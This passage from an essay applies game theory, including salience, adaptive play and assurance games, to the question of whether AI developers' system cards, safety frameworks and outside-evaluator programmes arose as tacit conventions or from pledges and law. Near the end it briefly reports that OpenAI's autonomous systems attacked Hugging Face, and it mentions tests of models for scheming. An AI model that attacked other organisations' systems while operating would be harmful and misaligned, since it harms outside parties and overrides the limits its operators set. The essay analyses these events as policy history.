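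Disclosure therefore also lets firms learn whether others are holding back. But Fudenberg and Koh also find that more transparency can make matters worse. When a firm can quickly detect that its rival has stopped, it loses less by waiting for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops. The same could happen with publishing, since a developer that expects to read its rival's system card within days may prefer to see it before deciding what to put in its own. Going first is less risky with publishing, however, because stopping is irreversible in the model, while a developer that publishes one card and gets no response from rivals can choose not to publish the next.

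## How can firms settle on the same practice without talking?

Two developers may each want to disclose as long as the other does, but do it in ways that help neither. Suppose one publishes a system card whenever it releases a model, and the other publishes one report each January on everything it released the previous year. Customers can't easily compare the two, so neither firm gets much credit. The same problem arises if both publish cards on release day with a section on biological weapons, but one has tested whether its model can answer exam questions and the other whether its model can help a novice in a laboratory.

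The two-developer example leaves out this problem because it allows only two choices, reporting and withholding. Real firms have to choose what to publish, when, and by which tests. With two possible dates, two formats and five sets of tests, there are 20 combinations, and two firms that chose at random would match one time in 20. In *Social Coordination and Social Change*, the economist H. Peyton Young (1996) models such choices as a game about which game to play. Each party names a set of rules, and nobody gains anything unless they all name the same set. Developers could probably agree on one set of rules in an afternoon's meeting, but without a meeting each has to guess what the others will choose while the others do the same.

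### Picking what stands out

People do better than chance at this kind of guessing. The economist Thomas Schelling described a game in which two people who can't communicate each write down "heads" or "tails", and win if they write the same word. The payoffs favour neither word, but substantial majorities choose heads in controlled experiments, as Sugden recounts in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*. If 80% of people choose heads, two strangers match 68% of the time, against 50% if they choose at random.

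Heads is salient, meaning it stands out to everyone. Lewis used salience to explain how people coordinate. They may pick the salient option as a last resort, when they have no better reason to pick anything. Or they may lack that habit but expect others to have it, or expect others to expect it. Any mixture of these will lead them to the same choice.

Lewis thought precedent was one kind of salience, since an option can stand out because it worked last time. In Oberlin, Ohio, where he once lived, local telephone calls used to cut off without warning after three minutes, and by convention the original caller rang back. Residents didn't need to discuss this, because they could remember that ringing back had worked when they were the caller and waiting had worked when they weren't, and suppose that everyone else remembered the same.

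Release day stands out to AI developers as a time to publish because every model has one. The first thorough system card would stand out as a format because there was nothing else to copy. But sometimes more than one option stands out. *Social Norms* (Young, 2007) describes experiments in which two people could divide a pile of chips however they liked but lost them all if they didn't agree in time. Most pairs split the chips equally when they were worth the same to both players. When the chips were worth more to one player, some people thought of splitting the chips equally and others of splitting the money equally, and many more pairs failed to agree. A large developer and a small one could have similar trouble settling on "the same amount" of testing, which might mean the same tests or the same share of revenue spent on testing.

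### Why press red?

Gilbert argued in *Rationality and Salience* (1989) that salience alone gives a perfectly rational person no reason to act. In her example, a kidnapper puts two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells, each with four coloured buttons. They will go free if both press the same colour, and otherwise they will die. The kidnapper then plays them a radio report about the President's birthday party, where the tablecloths, the waiters' jackets and all the food will be red. Red now stands out for both, and each knows it stands out for the other.

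Most of us would press red. But if Sally reasons strictly, she knows only that she should press red if Joe will. When she puts herself in his place to predict what he will do, she finds that his choice depends on hers in the same way. Asking what he thinks she will think gets her no further.

The philosopher Jane Heal had argued that rational people would choose the salient option because it was the only way to coordinate, or at least the most reliable. Gilbert answers that any colour would work equally well if both prisoners chose it. Red is more reliable only if people tend to choose what stands out, and that tendency is a fact about human beings that doesn't follow from rationality. She also imagines the radio reporting that both prisoners have a phobia of red and will avoid it no matter what. Red would then stand out even more, but neither prisoner would have any reason to press it.

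Developers who know only that everyone has noticed a certain test are in Sally's position. Each may realise that the test is the obvious one to run and still not know whether its rivals will run it.

### What a track record leaves open

Goyal and Janssen (1996) argue in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* that a record of past choices isn't enough for players to learn to coordinate. Suppose two players who have to match their choices have both just chosen the first of two options. One may conclude that they will keep choosing it, and the other that they will alternate between the two. Both rules fit what has happened, but the players will fail to match next time. A longer record eliminates some rules but always leaves infinitely many. For example, if two developers have each published biology results with their last four models, they could be following the rule "always publish them"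 or the rule "publish them until the results are alarming".

A rational firm might learn which rule its rival is following by Bayesian updating. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who update this way eventually predict each other correctly, but only if their initial beliefs satisfy a demanding condition. In the simplest version, each player must start by giving some probability to the strategy the other is actually following.

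An example adapted from Goyal and Janssen shows why the condition matters. Suppose firm B will always publish system cards, but firm A is certain that B will eventually stop, and at each release thinks there is a two-thirds chance that B will stop then. After 20 cards in a row, A still thinks the chance of another is only one in three, because it never considered the possibility that B would always publish. If A had given that possibility even a 1% chance at the start, it would have been 71% sure of it after five cards and 99.8% sure after ten. Goyal and Janssen point out that B could follow far more strategies than A can give any probability to. They conclude that if both firms happen to start with suitable beliefs, this is itself a kind of convention.

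They allow an exception when two firms have to match on one of three test suites and share no names for the suites that would make one stand out. Each firm picks a suite at random. If they pick different suites, both can rule those two out and choose the third. This is the only best plan that treats the suites alike, so two firms that each look for the best joint plan will both find it. With only two suites, there is no third to choose, and once the firms match they can again disagree about whether to keep using the same suite or alternate.

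### Compared with the presupposition objection

The regress about salience resembles the presupposition objection. According to that objection, an implicit agreement can create a norm only if the parties already accept another norm. In the regress, people can form a convention only if they already share some way of continuing a pattern. In both cases, a theory meant to explain all norms or all conventions from nothing will fail, but one meant to explain only some of them may succeed. Goyal and Janssen accept this and endorse the view that social scientists should assume some coordination in order to explain the rest. Developers' staff are already coordinated in many ways, including through habits they brought from academic science.

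An implicit agreement requires something that already binds the parties, whereas a convention requires only that they tend to notice the same things and expect the same thing to come next. Nobody has to show that this tendency is rational or right. Gilbert herself suggests that people may be instinctively drawn to whatever stands out, and that evolution could have favoured this instinct because it is useful to anyone whose neighbours share it.

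In 2003 Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden argued that Lewis had never tried to derive conventions from rationality alone. They reconstructed his idea of common knowledge, which concerns what people have reason to believe, as Sugden (2019) explains in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, and not what they actually believe or know. Common knowledge in this sense begins with a public event. Suppose that all the major developers publish system cards in the same spring. Each has reason to believe that this happened, and that the others have reason to believe it too. Each also has reason to expect more cards next time. If the firms draw the same sort of conclusions from the same evidence, and have reason to think that they do, then each has reason to believe that the others expect more cards, and that the others believe the same about it, and so on without end. No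 executive has to think through the whole series. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Peter Vanderschraaf and Giacomo Sillari see less distance between Lewis's idea and later definitions of common knowledge.)

The reconstruction assumes that people share standards of inference, whereas Gilbert asked what rational agents could work out without that assumption, so it doesn't refute her. But her argument then counts much less against an account of real firms. Sally and Joe, as she describes them, know nothing about how people usually behave. Real executives have learned from living among other people what others tend to notice, and they know that their rivals have learned much the same.

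Goyal and Janssen's point about rival rules has a similar answer. Lewis thought that we notice some analogies between past and present cases and ignore countless others, and that different people mostly notice the same ones. Sugden imagines a resident of Oberlin whose last ten dropped calls fit a pattern in which the caller rings back on Mondays, Thursdays and Fridays and waits on other days. She would be unlikely to notice this pattern. If the caller had always rung back, she would notice at once and expect it to continue. Sugden recommends relying on whatever pattern seems most natural, unless one has a good reason not to. This is good advice for each person, and it still works if everyone follows it.

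Natural analogies eliminate arbitrary rules but can leave more than one sensible rule. Suppose a new developer has seen five system cards, each published with a rival's largest model. It won't conclude that firms publish cards only in months whose names contain an "r", but it could reasonably conclude that they publish cards with their largest models, with every model, or with any model notably more capable than the last. All three rules are natural and fit the five cards. Firms that only watch one another will therefore probably converge on the broad habit of publishing cards sooner than on its details.

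### Young's model of adaptive play

Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, showed that a group can learn to coordinate without common knowledge and with only a little rationality. In his model, which he called adaptive play, players look at some of what others did recently, choose the best reply to it, and occasionally make a mistake. In the informal account in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (Bokrantz, 2010), a player draws a random sample of k plays from the last m before each round and treats it as a forecast of what others will do.

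Suppose two developers repeatedly release models at the same time, and each looks at five of the other's last ten releases. The payoffs are those of the assurance game with a penalty r for lone silence, where a firm does best to report if it thinks its rival will report with probability at least 1/r. This threshold is 2/3 when r is 1.5 and 1/3 when r is 3. With the smaller penalty, a firm reports only if at least four of the five releases in its sample came with a report, since three out of five falls short of 2/3. With the larger penalty, two out of five are enough.

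If both firms reported at each of their last ten releases, every possible sample contains five reports, so both will report again and keep doing so until one makes a mistake. Likewise, if neither firm reported at any of its last ten releases, both will stay silent until one makes a mistake. When the record is mixed, a firm's choice can depend on which releases it happens to sample. If B reported at exactly half of its last ten releases, A has about a 10% chance of drawing a sample that leads it to report when r is 1.5, and about a 90% chance when r is 3.

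Seeing only part of the record helps firms settle on a practice. Bokrantz describes a game in which two players do well only if one yields and the other doesn't. If both see the complete record, they always make the same choice as each other, so if they have never coordinated, they never will. If they draw different samples from the record, they will eventually make different choices. Work on adaptive play has commonly assumed that players sample at most half of the record. Holdahl and van den Nouweland (2024), in *Minimally incomplete sampling and convergence of adaptive play in 2×2 games*, proved that when two players have two options each, they will settle on a convention as long as their samples are incomplete by any amount.

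Now suppose that a firm occasionally does the opposite of what its sample recommends, because testing overran or somebody wanted to try something new. A few such lapses can start a move from one practice to the other. When r is 1.5 and both firms have been reporting, two lapses by B are enough. There is a 22% chance that A's next sample includes both, in which case A sees only three reports out of five and withholds. B may then notice that A withheld and do the same, and with some bad luck in the sampling, the record will eventually show only withholding. To get back to reporting, B would have to report by mistake four times within ten releases.

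| | r = 1.5 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A firm reports if it thinks the chance of its rival reporting is at least | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Reports it must see in a sample of five | 4 | 2 |
| Slips that could start a move from reporting to silence | 2 | 4 |
| Slips that could start a move from silence to reporting | 4 | 2 |

If a firm slips at 1% of its releases, the chance that it slips at least twice in a given ten releases is about 1 in 230, and the chance that it slips at least four times is about 1 in 500,000. So when r is 1.5, the slips that could end reporting are about 2,000 times as common as those that could end silence. This ratio grows as slips become rarer. Over a long enough period, the firms are silent nearly all the time, although each would get 3 instead of 1 if both reported. When r is 3, they report nearly all the time.

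Young proved a general result of this kind for games with two players, two options and two stable outcomes. As slips become very rare, the practice with the lower threshold prevails in the long run. Game theorists call this practice risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option. In this example, reporting is risk-dominant if r is more than 2. A penalty between 1 and 2 is large enough to keep firms reporting once they have started, but silence is still risk-dominant.

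The "long run" here can mean centuries. If each firm releases a model every two months, ten releases take 20 months, and 230 such stretches take almost four centuries. For an industry a few years old, what the first firms happened to do probably matters far more than which practice is risk-dominant. More frequent slips would shorten the wait. If a firm slips 10% of the time, it has a 26% chance of slipping at least twice in ten releases and a 1.3% chance of slipping at least four times.

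The result also depends on how firms learn. Bokrantz describes a variant by Sjaak Hurkens in which players may count the same past event more than once. A single mistake can then overturn a convention in either direction, and risk dominance no longer decides the outcome. Developers could come close to this if they all kept drawing lessons from the same notorious release. *Inertial Coordination Games* (Koh, Li and Uzui, 2024) uses a different model, in which players gradually learn about a fact that affects their payoffs. They eventually settle on the risk-dominant action only if they learn slowly enough.

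Young's players are also less calculating than a real company, because they take their rivals' behaviour as given. A developer that understood the process could depart from the convention on purpose. When r is 3, it could break a convention of silence by reporting alone at two releases. It would lose 1 each time, but if its rival noticed both reports and followed, it would gain 2 at every release afterwards. When r is 1.5, it would have to report alone four times. A firm can lead like this without any agreement, but it must be able to absorb the early losses.

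### Which test becomes the standard?

The same approach suggests which tests developers are likely to converge on. Young compares commodities that people might use as money. If each is worth something only when both parties to a trade accept it, people tend to settle on the best one. But some commodities are also useful as jewellery, whatever other people use as money, and this can lead people to settle on a worse form of money.

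Suppose two firms each choose between two tests. Running test X is worth 1 to a firm because it guides the firm's own engineers, plus 4 if both firms run it, because customers can then compare results. Test Y is worth 2.5 to a firm that runs it, plus 2 if both do. Each firm would get 5 if both chose X and 4.5 if both chose Y. But a firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to choose either test expects 3 from X and 3.5 from Y, so firms tend to settle on Y. Developers who converge without talking are therefore likely to favour tests that are useful to run alone, even when another test would make for better comparisons.

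Firms may also disagree about which test is best. In Young's example, a married couple's property can belong to the husband, to the wife, or to both jointly. Sole ownership is worth 5 to the owner and 1 to the other, and joint ownership is worth 3 to each. The same payoffs could apply to two developers, A and B, choosing between a test suite that favours A, one that favours B, and a mixture. If A's favourite is the standard, B has reason to abandon it once it sees a one-in-four chance that A will use the mixture, or a one-in-six chance that A will use B's favourite. If the mixture is the standard, neither firm has reason to abandon it until it sees a three-in-eight chance that the other will switch. Compromises therefore tend to last longer than one-sided standards.

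Something like this seems to have happened with American farm leases. According to Young, more than half of the leases in Illinois in the late 20th century divided the crop between landlord and tenant in fixed shares, and over 90% of those gave the landlord one-half, two-fifths or one-third. In theory, the best split depends on the circumstances of the two parties. Each landlord presumably discussed terms with the tenant, so the individual contracts are explicit, but it seems unlikely that thousands of farmers met to agree on these three fractions.

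### Talking and silence in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments on price-fixing can show how much talking helps firms coordinate, because the researchers know whether participants talked. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (2012), Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann had participants play firms that repeatedly set prices for identical goods, so customers bought from whoever was cheapest. The markets had two, four, six or eight firms. Participants could exchange messages in some markets and could only watch one another's prices in others.

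Fonseca and Normann found that talking raised profits in markets of every size and helped most in medium-sized ones. Groups that had talked kept prices high after the experimenters cut off communication.

There was no explicit contact in the silent markets, because the experimenters controlled the only channel of communication. The results are discouraging for silent coordination among more than a few firms, which is roughly the number of frontier developers. But the participants had a harder problem than choosing a common test, since each could gain immediately by undercutting the others. Some of the benefit of talking may have come from making promises and settling quarrels rather than from choosing a price. Prices also stayed high after the messages stopped, so an observer who arrived late might have concluded that the firms had never talked.

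### Thursdays in Perth

Petrol prices in Perth, Australia, are an unusually detailed record of firms learning to coordinate outside the laboratory. Since 2001, a state scheme has required every station to submit its price for the next day and keep it fixed throughout that day. The scheme publishes the prices, so retailers can see all their rivals' prices every day. *Learning to Coordinate* (2019), by David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos, analyses 15 years of these prices.

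Partway through the period, the retailers moved to a new pricing pattern over about three years. The largest firms, above all BP, led the way by experimenting with prices that their rivals could see and copy. The retailers eventually settled on two simple rules, a price jump every Thursday and then cuts of about two cents a litre each day until the next jump. Competition softened and the retailers' margins rose.

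BP's experiments were somewhat like a firm deliberately departing from current practice to get its rivals to adopt a new one. Thursday stood out as the day to raise prices once a large firm had done so several times, though nothing about petrol makes it the right day. The firms also converged on rules simple enough for anyone watching to recognise.

Prices alone can't rule out private contact. However, firms secretly in touch could have chosen a day in a single phone call, so three years of trial and error fit somewhat better with learning without communication. This doesn't settle whether such leadership counts as unlawful price-fixing. Perth is probably close to a best case for what AI developers could do. The retailers had to choose only a day and a number, and a law made every move visible within a day, whereas a developer may wait months for a rival's next system card and then struggle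 to tell whether the rival's tests match its own.

### Ninety days to fix a flaw

Security researchers who find a flaw in another company's software have to decide how long to keep it secret. If they publish at once, attackers can use the flaw before the company fixes it, but if they wait indefinitely, the company may never fix it. In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, reports each one privately to the software's maker, and publishes the details after 90 days whether or not the maker has fixed it.

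The deadline could have been different from 90 days. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of flaws, had been using 45 days, and Google itself had suggested 60 in 2010. But 90 became a common choice, and GitHub's security researchers and Facebook later adopted it. In February 2015 Project Zero reported that software makers had fixed 154 of the flaws it had found, 85% of them within the deadline. Of the flaws it had reported since the previous October, makers had fixed 73, 95% of them within the deadline.

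The deadline works much like a salient precedent for the researchers who report flaws. A team that picks 90 days doesn't have to justify the number, and software makers already know how to plan for it. But the deadline is mainly a threat to the makers. A company that fixes a flaw on day 85 may not care what other companies do and only want to avoid having an unfixed flaw made public.

Explicit contact can't be ruled out here, and some of it was public. Google announced its policy, and every report to a software maker was a direct message with a deadline. In January 2015 Microsoft complained that Google's Project Zero had published a Windows flaw two days before a fix was due. The following month Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for makers that had a fix on the way. The 90-day deadline may have spread between teams by imitation, but the firms worked out at least one exception to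 it by arguing about it.

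## Did AI developers' disclosure and evaluation practices arise this way?

Perth's petrol stations left a complete record of their prices but no record of any conversation. AI developers, by contrast, release major models only every few months, so there are few moves to study. They have also signed several public pledges, and two large jurisdictions have since written disclosure into law. Any evidence of a convention that arose without agreement would have to come from the short periods between pledges.

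### From GPT-2 to the first system cards

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the full version, because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages, watched for misuse, and released the full model in November. No law or pledge required this and no rival was doing it, so of the five explanations only independent interest fits. OpenAI hoped to start a discussion about publication norms, but other developers didn't immediately adopt staged release. In August two computer scientists from Brown University published their own replica of the full model, and in September Salesforce released a model of about the same size all at once.

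Model cards spread after Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document that sets out what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. OpenAI published one for GPT-2 that November and credited the paper. The proposal was easy to copy because it had a name and a list of headings. But copying a format once doesn't make it a convention, and nothing suggests that OpenAI would have dropped its card if Google had abandoned the idea.

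OpenAI published a document called a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022, and another for GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 card described tests by an outside group that later became METR. But OpenAI refused to reveal GPT-4's size, training data or hardware, citing both competition and safety. Similarly, the managers in von Hippel's steel study shared what any competent rival could work out and withheld what gave them a lead.

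Google included a model card in its report on PaLM 2 that May, and Anthropic published one for Claude 2 in July. Within about four months, three rivals had published broadly similar documents with no known agreement between them. These releases are the best candidate for a convention in the early history of the cards, but they cover only three firms and one round of releases, and each firm had its own reasons to publish.

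### The pledges

On July 21, 2023, seven companies, including those three, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have their models tested before release, partly by outsiders, and to publish reports on significant new models. Explicit agreement explains the cards published since then at least as well as convention does. The pledge may have done little more than describe what some signatories already did, in which case a young convention came first. The two explanations are hard to separate because the record before the pledge is so short.

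Developers published safety frameworks for a longer period without a pledge specific to them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024. The three firms could have addressed the problem in many other ways, but their frameworks share a structure. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), a study of how developers revise these documents, each one defines levels of dangerous ability, commits the firm to tests for them, and specifies what follows if a model reaches one.

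Imitation is a plausible explanation for this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes the company's long-standing aim of getting companies to compete on safety in a "race to the top". In Young's terms, Anthropic was by this account deliberately departing from current practice in the hope that others would follow.

But the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In its response, OpenAI described a "risk-informed development policy" it was preparing and explained why it preferred that name to "responsible scaling policy". OpenAI had clearly read its rival's document, but either that document or the government's request could have been enough to prompt its own policy.

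Four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish one each before the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025. The first draft of xAI's framework in Zhu's collection dates from February 10, 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, so the explicit pledge and its deadline are the obvious explanation for it. Anthropic had published its policy eight months before the Seoul summit, so the pledge can't explain that policy, and firms can follow the same practice for different reasons depending on when they adopted it.

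### What the law now requires

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. That September California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks.

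Both regimes also cover revisions. As Zhu explains, a large developer in California that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. Signatories of the EU code must reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog of how and why the text changed.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company's recent system cards cite alongside its scaling policy, is part of this legal regime. The first version dates from December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Zhu found that the framework's promise to justify material updates within thirty days follows the statute almost word for word, so the promise can be explained by the law without a theory of convention.

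The law explains why a large developer publishes some framework and some report, but much less of what they contain. California requires developers to disclose how far outsiders took part in their assessments, but doesn't require them to involve any. The EU code does expect outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions, but the detailed reports go to the AI Office, not the public. Neither regime requires a chapter on a model's possible welfare, a marked-up copy of every revised framework, or desks in the developer's office for outside evaluators. Convention or independent interest may still explain those practices.

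### Late and missing cards

Several developers released important models in 2025 without a model card, before SB 53 became law. Three observations can help test whether publishing one was already a norm: whether the developers gave an excuse, whether their peers criticised them, and whether they published the missing card later.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. It said that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. But it published a short card about three weeks later, well before general availability, and a fuller one after critics complained that the first contained little. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a card in April, and a spokesperson said it would not get a separate one because it was not a frontier model. A month later, OpenAI launched a web page of safety results that included GPT-4.1.

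Both firms accepted that there was a rule and argued that it didn't apply, or didn't apply yet. This is how firms behave when they accept a norm and interpret it in their own favour. OpenAI's excuse was also based on a real ambiguity, since past cards don't show whether the rule covers every model or only the most capable ones.

However, Google and OpenAI had both signed the White House and Seoul pledges. The White House pledge covered significant new models, and "experimental" and "not a frontier model" are the excuses one would expect from a firm trying to stay within that wording. The firms may have thought they owed an explanation to the governments and the public they had made promises to, rather than to each other. So although the excuses are good evidence that the firms felt an obligation, they do little to show whether it came from the pledges or from a convention among developers.

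The Grok 4 case is more informative because employees of rival developers criticized the release. xAI released the model in July 2025 without a model card. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this reckless and a break from the practice of the other major developers, who at least did some testing and documentation. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said he was somewhat reluctant to comment on a competitor, but called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible.

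Marks based the complaint on the practice itself as well as on the danger. On Monti's account, this kind of criticism makes people accountable to one another. But Marks and Barak were speaking for themselves, and an employee's post doesn't bind the employer. xAI had also signed the Seoul pledge, so a critic could have made the same complaint even if no convention existed.

xAI published a short card for Grok 4 about six weeks after the release. It could have been giving in to the criticism. But on August 2, between the release and the card, EU obligations had begun to apply to new general-purpose models, and xAI was revising its safety framework that same month. The repair fits a norm and it fits a firm tidying up its paperwork for regulators.

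By 2026 such lapses were harder to find among the largest developers, and questions had shifted to the quality of what they published. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI raised some figures for GPT-6 Astra after launch and kept changing others. Rivals are much less likely to notice a changed figure than a missing card.

Developers could share a norm of publishing cards without sharing a norm of publishing long ones. The researchers David Rein and Andy Jones argued in July 2026 over whether long safety reports are a norm, and the lengths of the cards suggest that they aren't, or not yet. The cards that Campsie and colleagues collected average about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's are the longest on average. OpenAI's longest card, for GPT-6 Astra, is shorter than the collection's average, at about 28,000 words according to Free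 Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index of 28 models from nine developers. Writing long cards looks more like Anthropic's own habit than a standard its rivals feel bound by, though publishing a card at all is much more widespread.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

People seldom write down that they will keep a practice only while others do, but some AI developers have come close. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" dangerous abilities without comparable protection. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider, when deciding whether to deploy a model, how much risk the model would add to what competitors' models already pose. Zhu notes that the previous version had no such provision.

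OpenAI's clause has the form of a conditional strategy in which a developer keeps its safeguards as long as the others keep theirs. Because the framework is public, every rival can see that a careless release might lead OpenAI to relax its safeguards too. That could deter a rival that would suffer if safeguards weakened generally, much as the threat of retaliation does in a repeated game. It could also make a nervous rival less confident that the safeguards will last.

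Even a firm that cared only about public safety might adopt such a clause. If a rival has already released a dangerous model with no safeguards, people who want to misuse AI can use that one, so OpenAI's precautions prevent less harm than before. Such a firm's best choice would still depend on what the others did, as in an assurance game, but it wouldn't be threatening or punishing them.

In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to pause training of a sufficiently dangerous model until the required security was in place. Version 3.0, from 2026, replaced this with a promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up, it will delay as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk, unless it comes to believe that it has lost its lead. The promise depends on how close competitors are, not on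 whether they take precautions. Anthropic explained that it wanted unilateral commitments it could achieve in the current environment, and that the industry would have to deal with some risks multilaterally. It had concluded, in effect, that it could not keep the earlier promise on its own.

These clauses are written evidence that developers' restraint depends on their rivals, so independent interest is unlikely to explain all of it. They are weaker evidence about disclosure, because they concern safeguards and delays. OpenAI's clause even suggests that the company would keep disclosing after a rival gave it grounds to relax. It said it would publicly acknowledge any such adjustment and share information to show that its safeguards were still stricter than the other developer's.

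### What firms disclose about their own revisions

Developers added clauses like these when they revised their frameworks, and readers don't always learn what a revision changed. To measure how often they do, Zhu collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with any explanations the firms had published for their revisions. He then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

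Developers had explained the revision in eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes. They identified 140 of these changes and omitted 118. For the other 134, they named the kind of commitment involved but not how it had changed, as when a developer writes in a changelog only that procedural commitments have changed. Zhu's "silent revision rate" is therefore 64% if the vague cases count as silent and 30% if they don't.

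Developers explain their revisions in different ways:

| Form of explanation | Revisions | Silent on the strict count |
|---|---|---|
| Marked-up copy showing every edit | 5, all by Anthropic | 0%, by construction |
| Itemised list of changes | 6 | 61% in the 5 that Zhu traced |
| Prose account | 4 | 70% in the 3 that Zhu traced |
| No explanation | 4, all by xAI | Not defined |

The gap between lists and prose could easily be chance. Anthropic has shown that a firm can produce marked-up copies, but it didn't produce one for its largest revision, which dropped the promise to pause. It explained that decision at length but didn't mention 27 of the revision's 86 material changes. If developers had a convention for reporting revisions, they would probably have converged on a form by now, and Anthropic hasn't settled on one even for its own revisions.

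Of 306 material changes to existing commitments in the frameworks, 230 weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Some of these changed only a few words. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" the pace of AI research from 2020–2024 rates. In the next version it dropped the figure and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" the capability levels.

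Zhu also found that developers were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. This gap depends on counting vague cases as silent. When only changes that the explanation left out altogether count, the figures are nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, and the result doesn't establish that the firms were concealing weakenings because they knew they were breaking a norm. No second person coded the changes independently. A language model assisted with the first pass, and language models did all the reliability checks.

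The weakening matters more to the theory of conventions than the silence does. Nine of the twelve pairs weakened more commitments than they strengthened. This could be a conditional practice unravelling, with each firm loosening its framework because it sees the others loosening theirs. But the same pattern could arise without any firm paying attention to the others. Each may have promised too much when the dangers were hypothetical, then found the promises hard to keep as its models approached the thresholds. The silence slightly favors this second explanation, because a firm can't respond to a change it hasn't noticed, and a rival that relied on the published explanations would have missed many of the changes.

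Legal duties don't seem to have helped yet. The share of changes left unmentioned was 60% in the three explained revisions published before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five published afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect. A justification has to cover why a framework changed, but a firm can write one without listing what changed. Zhu proposes requiring firms to list the changes.

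The first version of OpenAI's framework committed the company to keep giving researchers and governments access to its models for outside evaluation. Version 2 kept only a discretionary clause, one of the changes missing from its twelve-item changelog.

### Outside evaluators: imitation or a common cause?

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these included tests of scheming, offensive hacking and planning laboratory work. In 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report using evidence that Anthropic hadn't published, including interviews with key employees.

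That summer OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August 2025. The two competitors arranged this explicitly, so it is clear how it arose. Like von Hippel's engineers, each firm gave something and got something. The leading developers can evidently talk to each other when they want to, so it is risky to assume that any later similarity between them arose without discussion.

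Embedding evaluators inside the companies is a better test case because two rivals did similar things within weeks of each other and the dates are known. In the summer of 2026 it emerged that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and more incidents followed. On September 2, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind and Anthropic were arguing for evolving industry practices, alongside government oversight, to avoid a "race to the bottom". A week later Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the information available to the research groups METR and Redwood for an independent audit.

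On September 12 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The same day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On September 29 both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page pact, which President Trump called "morally binding", calls for outside evaluators among other controls (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On October 15 Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

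If OpenAI was imitating Anthropic, it should have acted soon after Anthropic did, whenever that was, and copied details that could easily have been different. If both were responding to a common cause, the order should have been largely accidental, though the firm with the worst incidents might have been expected to act first and do the most. The details would then match what critics and officials were demanding.

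The September pledges look like imitation. Anthropic moved first, even though OpenAI's systems had attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI was the company facing a senator's questions. Altman made a very similar promise within a day. Two firms reacting separately to a summer of incidents would be unlikely to pick the same Saturday. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, treats Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions both the attack and Anthropic's plan as background to the pledge. The attack may explain why either firm made a promise that autumn, but Anthropic's promise explains the content and timing of OpenAI's. Private contact would also explain the timing.

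The programmes themselves are different because they followed an explicit agreement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both the company's own September commitment and the Accord. OpenAI presented its programme as fulfilling the Accord and, as Mowshowitz noticed, didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. That is true legally, but OpenAI had made a promise to the president together with five other companies, which is more than a convention.

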